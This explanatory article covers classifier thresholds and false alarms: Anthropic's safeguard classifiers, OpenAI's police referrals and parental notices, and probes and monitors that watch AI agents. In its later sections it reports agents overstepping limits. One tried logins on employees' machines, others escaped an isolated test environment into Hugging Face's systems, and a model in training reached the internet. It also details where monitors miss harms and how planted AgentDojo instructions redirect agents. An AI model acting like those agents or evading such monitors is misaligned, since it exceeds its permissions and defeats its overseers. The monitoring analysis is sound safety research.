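Some evidence suggests that the cybersecurity classifiers improved and did not just become more lenient. Anthropic's automated attacker, which can call the target model up to 400 times in each run at a task, completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. In a revised test, Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5, even though it blocked less defensive work. If Anthropic had only made the classifiers more lenient, resistance should have fallen. The company also reports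 that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

### The cost to users

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the classifiers' interventions. Biologists had more reason to complain. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still unusable for professional research and drug development after the August update.

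On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap of 5.1 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score, apart from chance variation between runs. The classifiers probably intervened in more than 5% of the tasks, because the weaker model that took over may have solved some of them anyway, and Mythos would not have solved all of them either. The loss will be smaller for coders whose work has nothing to do with security and larger for security specialists.

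On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also bills for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, to discourage organised attempts to defeat the safeguards. It bills for these requests in biology, distillation and language-model development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity must therefore have the highest rate of the four categories.

Anthropic's main reply to complaints is that the alternative was a later release. Thezvi similarly argues that without the broad safeguards, users would have had Opus for all of their requests instead of 5% of them. Fable costs more than Opus and came with mandatory 30-day retention of business customers' data, but nobody has to use it.

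This is a good argument for releasing Fable with broad safeguards rather than not releasing it, but a weaker one for where Anthropic set the boundary. In the example from the first section, acting on every alert was better than ignoring them all, even at a threshold that produced too many alerts. Fable's classifiers could likewise have been worth having while still blocking too much. The August rewrite shows that more precise rules made many of the early biology blocks unnecessary, but not that Anthropic could have written those rules before June.

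### Different boundaries for different users

Vetted users can get a more permissive threshold through two Anthropic programs, the Cyber Verification Program for people who defend computer systems and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Participants in the second can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology, but its other safeguards stay in place. Japan's earthquake forecasts also serve users with different needs, but railways and app makers there set their own thresholds, while Anthropic sets the threshold for its users.

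Verifying who sent a request changes the base rate of attacks. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind comes from an attacker when anyone can send it, but only one in a million when the sender is a verified laboratory. If the cost-loss ratio is one in 100,000, Anthropic should block the request from the public and answer the laboratory. A false alarm also harms the laboratory more, because the blocked request is part of its daily work, which is another reason to give the laboratory a higher threshold.

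IT Brief New Zealand lists four categories in Anthropic's cybersecurity policy: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers are meant to block the first two for the general public. Verification mainly affects the high-risk dual-use category, which includes penetration testing, where a security specialist, with permission, attacks a client's system to find its weak points. A specialist's request may be worded the same as a criminal's, so knowing who sent it helps more than reading the text more accurately would.

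Verifying users also leads to errors. An attacker might steal a verified account or get a job at a verified organisation, and would then face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user. A student, a small laboratory or an independent security researcher may be harmless but unable to prove it. When Fable 5.1 came out, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access.

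Anthropic also relaxes the boundary by task instead of by person. Business customers who have not joined the verification programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. They benefit from the stronger model but cannot give it arbitrary requests.

For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the company says it is also factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards, but it does not list them. So two people could send the same request and get different results, and neither would know whether the wording or the account made the difference.

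## When ChatGPT conversations are reported to police or parents

When one of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocks a request, the user gets a weaker answer or none. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also scans conversations automatically, but some of its alerts lead to a police visit to the user or a message to a teenager's parents. A false alarm can do lasting harm to someone who only wrote something disturbing, and failing to flag a real danger can lead to deaths.

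### From a flagged chat to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chain of decisions, each with its own threshold.

| Step | Evidence | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Words, images and behaviour that resemble signs of violence | No action, or a flag |
| Human review | The flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour | Dismissal, a ban or a closer look |
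| Investigation | The same material, assessed against structured criteria for risk | No referral, or a referral to police |

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". At every step, the proxy for violence is what the user typed or uploaded. Reviewers understand context better than software does, but they usually cannot find out whether the user owns a gun or has attacked anyone before. The police are the first who can check, which is a reason to involve them early, although sending armed officers to gather information has serious drawbacks.

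Reviewers can also undo a correct flag. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's software flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company suspended the account but restored it after a human review. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and with assault. These are one side's claims, and the complaint may leave out the reviewers' reasons for restoring the account.

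A ban stops the user from getting more help through that account and stops OpenAI from learning more from it. If the user opens a second account without being recognised, reviewers may see the new conversations without the old ones, or may not see the new ones at all. Banned users can appeal, but in its description OpenAI does not mention a way to contest a police referral or say whether the user ever learns of one.

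### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the descriptions were a sign of real violence to come and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

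On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and then five students and a teacher at the local school, according to the authorities. About two dozen other people were injured. She then killed herself.

Sixteen days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

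The company's internal decision is now in dispute. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the newer complaints' unproven allegations that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that the public relations side of the company overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the executive named in the complaints had taken part, and denied that public relations had influenced the decision.

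Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. The police would have had eight months, and might have found grounds to intervene or visited and found none. They could also have combined the chats with other evidence. The Decoder notes that the attacker had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, which OpenAI had no obvious way of knowing.

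### What "credible" and "imminent" exclude

A standard that requires a threat to be both credible and imminent excludes threats that reviewers do not believe, such as fiction, jokes, role-play and plans that the user could not carry out. It also excludes threats that they may well believe but do not expect soon.

| Invented example | Credible? | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for help with a scene set during a shooting | No | No |
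| A user writes "I'll kill my boss tonight" and then jokes about it | Doubtful | Yes, if meant |
| A user names a target and shows a gun, but gives no date | Yes | Not shown |
| A user names a target, shows a gun and says "tomorrow" | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's statements do not show which word in the standard kept the Tumbler Ridge account below the threshold. If the complaints' claims about the investigators are accurate, the account met the credibility requirement, and the disagreement was about imminence or something outside the standard.

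Requiring a threat to be "imminent" can exclude much of the risk a user poses. Suppose a reviewer thinks a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone in the next year, and that every week is equally likely. The chance for the coming week is then about 0.1%. The user is no less dangerous, but a reviewer who considers only the coming week will see a risk about one-fiftieth as large. In June 2025 OpenAI could ban a user or call the police, but it had no intermediate alert equivalent to a tornado watch.

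There are still good reasons to require imminence. Police can act quickly on an immediate danger, but in many places they have little power over someone who may become violent next year. Reporting less immediate risks also flags many more people who will never hurt anybody.

O'Leary's letter set out a more flexible standard. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can make a referral. Target and means are mainly evidence that a threat is credible, and timing is evidence that it is imminent. The standard still includes the words "credible" and "imminent", but reviewers can now infer from other signs what the user has not said. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account from June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

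OpenAI's April post says that there may still be "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" when a user has not given those details. It is hard to tell how far the threshold moved, because "potential risk", like "possible" in a weather warning, could mean almost any probability. An earlier version of the policy, quoted by Futurism, said only that OpenAI "may refer" a case with an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The April post says that OpenAI does notify the police, which leaves it less room to decide against doing so.

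### How one miss can move a threshold

Before the killings, OpenAI faced objections to reporting users at all. Futurism asked how the company would find a user's exact location for the emergency services, and how it would deal with "swatters", who make violent threats in someone else's name to send armed police to that person's home.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff used about ten cases to work out criteria for referrals. OpenAI's investigators wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that the company typically referred. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company cited the distress that an unannounced police visit causes a young person and their family.

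One case involved a Texas teenager who acted out school shootings with ChatGPT for hours at a time. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of his school and photographs of classmates he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

According to published descriptions, the Texas chats contained at least as much about target and means as the Tumbler Ridge ones, so a standard loose enough to flag the Tumbler Ridge account would probably also flag the Texas one. If the teenager never hurts anyone, that referral will count as a false alarm, though many parents at his school would have wanted the police to make it. OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account doesn't indicate how many accounts like the Texas one it would also refer.

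The public learned of the miss after eight people died. It led to a meeting with Canadian ministers, at least 37 lawsuits and a written apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Fortune (2026) reported. A false alarm may be known only to the police officers and the person they visited. If a company lowers its threshold after each publicised miss but rarely hears about its false alarms, it has little evidence to show when it has lowered the threshold too far. By contrast, American tornado forecasters had an official false alarm ratio when they raised their threshold in 2012.

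The killings explain only part of the revision. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun consulting experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the standard was already loosening. After the ministers' meeting, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening the criteria and to reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors.

OpenAI can also now expect a lawsuit if it doesn't report a user who then kills someone, while an unnecessary report mostly harms the user and wastes police time. As with the bank that blocks card payments, this encourages too many false alarms.

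The cost-loss rule needs one addition here, because a referral may fail to stop an attack. If *e* is the share of attacks that a correct referral would prevent, reporting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Suppose people judge one attack to be as bad as 10,000 unwarranted police visits, and the police could prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about in advance. Referring a conversation to the police would then be justified if the probability of an attack were at least one in 2,000. If the police could prevent only one in 50, the probability would have to be at least one in 200.

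Supporters of more reporting can point out that both figures are far below anything most people would call "credible". But the formula counts only the visits. Users who know a chatbot may report them may stop confiding in it, and it could then no longer steer those with violent thoughts towards help. And if 1,999 of every 2,000 referrals were false, police would probably stop treating them as urgent.

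### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate reported by the Wall Street Journal. A looser standard for referrals could explain the increase, but so could more users, better detectors or more reviewers, and the older figure is second-hand.

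Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists details OpenAI did not disclose, including the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests and any comparison with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations its software had flagged, how many referrals the police considered well founded, or what happened to people it had reported wrongly.

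Assuming ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 referrals in three months is one for every 6 million weekly users. The two figures cover different periods, but even if they matched, such a low rate would not show whether the threshold is right. The table gives three imaginary situations, each with exactly 200 referrals.

| Users preparing an attack | Referred correctly | Referred wrongly | Missed | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
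|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 10 | 190 | 190 | 5% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 160 | 40 | 4,840 | 3% | 20% |

In the first situation, the system works well. In the second, reviewers can hardly tell dangerous users from harmless ones, and a different threshold would not help much. In the third, reviewers judge well but report far too few people. The ratio of one in 6 million is the same in all three, because nearly all users are harmless and go unreported.

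OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. In one, according to Rijo, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over what the man had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because a sentence typed during a role-play can be misread without the rest of the conversation.

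The other was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It appears to be the one described in bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, in which a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. An OpenAI employee reviewed the messages and the company alerted the FBI. A court sentenced the man to eight years' probation and banned him from owning firearms or contacting the woman.

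These cases show that some referrals lead to serious action by the authorities. But OpenAI chose them, so we can't infer from them how the other 200 or so turned out.

Even with full access to the records, it would be hard to tell which referrals were false alarms. Forecasters can check a tornado warning against what happens, because the warning does not affect the tornado. If police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have intended one. The best available substitute for a known outcome is the investigators' judgement, based on whether they found a weapon, a plan or a frightened target. Attackers who were never referred are even harder to count, because OpenAI may hear only of those whose names reach the news.

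OpenAI has published better evidence on a different kind of harm. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than before but found the same number of abusive ones. This made it a better proxy, since each flag was nearly twice as likely to be correct. OpenAI could measure the improvement because a trained reviewer can tell whether an image shows abuse. Reviewers can't check flagged threats this way, because the text doesn't show whether the user will act on them.

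The April post also gives no time limit for reviewing flagged conversations and no count of those waiting. If review takes a week, an attack that was imminent when the software flagged the conversation may already have happened. Lowering the automated detectors' threshold without hiring more reviewers would lengthen the wait and so could increase misses.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months. It is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the people overseeing these safety systems are the same people who profit from the product. He wants a law requiring companies to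 report violent threats, enforced by an independent authority. Such a law would make referrals less dependent on a company's interests, but it could increase false alarms if it punished only failures to report.

### Notices to parents

Notifying a parent is a milder response than calling the police, so it can make sense at a lower probability of harm. In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's, but not read the conversations. If the software and then human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or phone notification, sharing only what they need to support the teenager's safety.

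When OpenAI launched these notices, it acknowledged that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and said this was better than staying silent. It was weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed danger, without putting numbers on either. Its judgement is plausible for most families, where a mistaken notice leads to an awkward conversation. But a mistaken notice does much more harm to a teenager whose parents are violent, or who was asking about something they wanted to keep from their parents.

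Distress is also far more common than preparation for an attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people. If a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about 57% of its flags would be correct. If one user in a million were preparing an attack, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates. These base rates cover users of all ages, and signs of planning in a chat are a proxy for a suicide attempt.

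In July 2026 OpenAI added a second kind of notice. Parents with linked accounts now learn when the company bans their child for violating its rules on violent threats or violent acts (24.hu, *Kulcsfontosságú funkciókkal bővült a ChatGPT szülői felügyelet módja*, 2026). OpenAI developed the feature with Moonshot, a company that monitors and counters violence online. Because the ban triggers the notice, parents can hear about a case that OpenAI does not consider imminent enough to report to the police. The notice partly makes up for the lack of a watch, but only for teenagers whose parents have linked their accounts.

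Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account of someone whose chats repeatedly end this way. The company is also working on notifying parents of these pauses. These added levels let OpenAI respond more mildly when the evidence is weaker. But notices about pauses would probably be wrong more often than notices about bans, which could produce a cry-wolf effect among parents.

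### Alerts from school surveillance software

OpenAI has not published false alarm ratios for its referrals or its notices to parents. The nearest figures come from software that American schools use to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, which used a product called Gaggle. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

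The officials therefore found something to deal with in about one alert in three, a higher share than for Finley's tornado forecasts or most sepsis alerts. But the software looked for signs of self-harm, drugs and bullying as well as shootings. If only planned attacks had counted as hits, the false alarm ratio would have been far higher. The officials' verdicts are also proxies, because a pupil whose alert they dismissed may have been in trouble.

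The figure cannot be applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators are meant to refer only the most serious cases, which should make a referral more likely to be correct than a typical school alert. But attacks are much rarer than the problems a school looks for, which makes a referral less likely to be correct.

The harm from a false alarm depended heavily on what the school did next. A pupil whose essay set off the software might only have had to explain it to a teacher. In Tennessee, however, police arrested a 13-year-old girl the same morning she made an offensive joke in a chat with friends. Her mother said that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school should have used the incident to teach her instead of calling the police.

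Lawrence had figures because its staff investigated the alerts and recorded what they found, and reporters could get those figures because the district is a public body. OpenAI is a private company, and the outcomes of its referrals are scattered among police forces in different countries. To calculate the same ratio, it would have to ask each force what its officers found.

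## Monitors that watch AI agents at work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's chat system. It may do something nobody authorised, such as posting a password or breaking into another computer, so many developers run a monitor that raises an alert when the agent's behaviour looks suspicious. Developers can often check whether an alert was right because logs record what the agent did, whereas OpenAI has no such record of what a ChatGPT user did after typing a threat. An agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and each step could trigger a false alarm.

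### What a monitor reads and what an alert does

A monitor can read the agent's actions, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers often use another language model to read actions or reasoning and return a probability that something is wrong. They read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score.

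A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that collecting them slowed a small model by less than 0.1%. A probe can also give a score before the agent has written anything. The agent's actions are closer to the harm, but an alert based on them may come too late, like a tornado warning issued only once the radar shows debris.

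How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alert does.

| Response to an alert | Cost of a false alarm | Rate to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing, unless someone has to search the log | Total number of alerts |
| Send it to a reviewer | A few minutes of work, or some computing | Share of harmless steps flagged |
| Stop the run | An interrupted task, perhaps hours of lost work | Share of harmless tasks with at least one flag |

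### Why a high AUROC can go with a useless alarm

Researchers usually summarise a monitor, as they do the sepsis models, by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one. This measure covers every possible threshold, including those no operator would use because half of all harmless tasks would set off an alarm.

Two imaginary monitors show the problem. Monitor A scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 10% below every harmless case. Monitor B scores every harmful case above exactly 90% of the harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. If the operator can accept alarms on 5% of harmless cases, monitor A catches 90% of the harmful cases, but monitor B catches none because 10% of harmless cases score higher than any harmful one.

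Gao's alternative is to fix a false-alarm budget first, meaning the highest acceptable false positive rate, and then choose the threshold that catches the most harm within it:

maximise the probability of detection at threshold *t*, subject to a false positive rate at *t* of no more than the budget.

Gao tried this on several monitors. Those in the first two rows below combine activations with information from the text, and those in the last two use only activations.

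| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught with a 5% budget | Caught with a 10% budget | Actual false positive rate with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions (activations at the last word) | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| The same, with activations averaged over the text | 0.92 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

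The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the agent reads an email or file containing an attacker's commands. The monitor with averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases within the 5% budget, while the monitor with the lower AUROC caught two. The 0.92 is for single attempts at a task, while the other figures are for whole cases.

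Choosing monitors by AUROC can therefore select the wrong one. When Gao trained a refusal monitor to do well only at low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But with a 10% budget, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection much worse.

### Thresholds applied to new tasks

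Gao chose the AgentDojo thresholds using 100 cases with harmless attempts, then applied those thresholds to different tasks. With a 10% false alarm budget, the three main monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20% of the new cases. The activation monitor had the 18.7% rate, and chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 500 trials, so the new tasks evidently differed from the old ones in some way that raised the scores. The monitor with averaged activations raised no false alarms and caught only 4 of the 38 harmful cases.

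False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of case, which an overall rate doesn't show. With a 5% budget, a monitor that read only text had a false positive rate of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from the 14 harmless cases that involved the chat program Slack. The rate for those cases was 14%, which is the more relevant figure for somebody whose agent works mainly in Slack.

These are small numbers from one small model. Gao also counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, so a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the monitor. That is a strict test when an agent tries each task only once. The results show that a developer has to check a threshold on the kind of work the agent will do, but not that such monitors generally fail.

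### False alarms per call and per task

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how the choice of unit changes the false alarm rate. In the experiment, one agent held a secret, such as a server password, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent kept asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent sometimes refused throughout and sometimes gave in. At every call (one request to the model, ending in a reply or the use of a tool), a probe read the first agent's activations and gave a score before the agent wrote anything.

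Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asked for the secret. In new episodes with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). It flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in.

Those episodes had a median of 23 calls. If flags were independent, a 5% rate per call would give a 69% chance of at least one flag in 23 calls, by the formula used earlier for fallbacks in chat sessions. Only 59% of the harmless episodes had at least one flag, because flags tended to occur in the same episodes. If every flag stopped the agent, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per call would still interrupt more than half of the harmless tasks.

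The risk grows quickly with the length of the task. The table assumes that flags are independent.

| Calls in the task | Harmless tasks flagged at 5% per call | Harmless tasks flagged at 0.1% per call | Rate per call that flags 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.005% |

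Gao notes that if flags on separate calls are not assumed to be independent, the share of tasks flagged can be anywhere from the flag rate per call to that rate multiplied by the number of calls. A developer therefore has to measure the rate for whole tasks directly rather than calculate it from the rate per call.

Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only about 5% of harmless episodes, but it caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Raghav chose this threshold using the test episodes, to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes to meet the same 5% target flagged 29% of harmless test episodes. This is probably because a probe gives unusually low scores to the harmless calls it was trained on, so a threshold that looks strict on those calls is too low for new ones.

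At the original threshold, 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. That share is higher than for most sepsis alerts, but leaks were common in the experiment, at about one call in 48. If one call in 10,000 were a leak and the probe performed equally well, about one flag in 670 would be real. If a company's agents made a million calls a day, a 5% rate would produce 50,000 flags a day, twice the number of alerts at the security centre in the first section.

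Some of the flags would also be benign triggers, raised by disclosures that the operator's rule allowed. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of the disclosures that followed, whether or not the rule allowed them. It had learned to recognise that a disclosure was coming, but not whether it would break the rule.

Raghav suggests sending a call to a reviewer when it crosses a low threshold, and stopping the agent when the episode crosses a high one. The reviewer should have information that the probe lacks, such as a draft of the agent's reply. Stopping the agent only when a second automatic check on the same input agreed did not help. The best such pair caught 9 leaking episodes, one fewer than the probe alone.

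### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to choose a threshold that limits false alarms for whole outputs. Their monitor scores each step by how likely the output is to be safe, and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold. To choose the threshold, they need past outputs labelled as safe or unsafe. They look at the lowest score each safe output reached, because that score determines whether the output would have set off an alarm. An output with 100 steps therefore counts as one case, and the limit already allows for its 100 chances of a false alarm.

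They offer a weaker and a stronger guarantee. The weaker one keeps the false positive rate within the limit on average, if one imagines repeating the whole procedure with many different sets of past outputs. With *n* safe outputs and a limit of *ε*, the cut-off may set off alarms on *k* of them as long as

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

With 100 safe outputs and a false-alarm limit of 10%, up to 9 of the outputs may set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate at a particular cut-off could still exceed the limit, because those 100 outputs might be unrepresentative.

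The stronger guarantee keeps the false positive rate within the limit with a stated confidence, such as 95%, so it requires a more cautious cut-off. Gao's AgentDojo test used this kind of guarantee. At most 4 of the 100 harmless cases could set off an alarm for a 10% limit, and only 1 for a 5% limit.

The stronger guarantee also requires more data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that none of its harmless tasks sets off an alarm. If the actual false positive rate were above 5%, the chance of no alarms in 59 independent tasks would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 harmless tasks are just enough for 95% confidence in a 5% limit. A 1% limit requires 299 tasks, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Gao had 23 harmless tasks for a test of a web-browsing agent, too few even for a 10% limit. The correct result was to set no threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.87.

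Schirmer and colleagues tested their method on step-by-step solutions to math problems and on harmful conversations. Both versions kept false alarms within their limits. They typically caught wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complicated method based on the kind of betting test described for sepsis alerts. The more complicated method caught more wrong solutions, but one version of it exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the models.

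The guarantee does not cover misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms, so how much the monitor catches depends on the proxy. The method caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80% in another using a general-purpose safety classifier. In the mathematics test, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a model trained to check each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions. The solving model's confidence in its words, which takes no extra work to measure, caught about half.

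Both guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Gao's AgentDojo threshold came with a correctly calculated 95% confidence that the false positive rate would be below 9%, but the rate was 18.7% on the new tasks because they came from a different mix.

The guarantee can also fail when tasks get longer. If a threshold flags 5% of harmless tasks with 20 steps, and steps are flagged independently, it will flag 40% of harmless tasks with 200 steps. Developers keep giving agents longer tasks, so a threshold based on last year's work may now be too low. The limit is also an average over all kinds of task, so the false alarm rate can exceed it for a group like the Slack users in Gao's test.

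### What OpenAI reports about its own monitors

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even if each action in it looks acceptable. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. False alarms are therefore easy to correct, but a user who has dismissed many of them may start to approve everything.

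OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative, and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It does not say how many there were or how many it removed. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one of these misses, the model explored other machines and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. Another company might have rated that as more severe, and the miss rate for serious incidents depends on what the developer counts as serious.

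The monitoring was not in place everywhere. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, this happened during internal cybersecurity tests. No alert threshold could have caught the breakout because, the article reports, OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were switched off during those tests.

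OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a broader system. Probes score every word or part of a word that the model produces, and automated investigators examine whatever the probes flag. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

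Under this rule, an alert that nobody can explain in time leads to a pause. That makes sense under the cost-loss rule if a pause does very little harm compared with a break-in. But the disruption from a false alarm then depends on how long staff take to recognise it. A false alert that they can dismiss in 10 minutes takes some of their attention, while one that takes an hour to dismiss also stops a training run.

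OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The cost-loss rule counts only the cost of responding to alerts, so it leaves out this expense, which OpenAI pays even when there are no alerts.

Another post, on 29 October, set out four layers of review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the probes in the first layer are set to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive work, a last automated check compares the agent's transcript with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person. Separate investigators look for security incidents that need a response and for odd behaviour that is only worth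 studying. For its most important training runs and its internal coding work, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the language model.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag to the next layer, which lets it estimate how many problems the probes miss. The developers in the previous two sections have not published a way to do this. Suppose the probes pass 900,000 sessions as harmless and OpenAI reviews 45,000 of them. If the reviewers find 9 real problems, the probes probably missed about 180. If the reviewers find none, the probes could still plausibly have missed up to about 60. The estimate counts only problems that the next layer can recognise.

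OpenAI has published more about the speed of its alerts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A real case in September is better evidence, because the replay was OpenAI's own test on an incident it had already studied. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, so urgent alerts were evidently not piling up that day.

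Neither the July nor the August post gives the number of alerts or the share that were false. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the quick response in September came from accurate monitors or from having enough staff to handle many false alarms.

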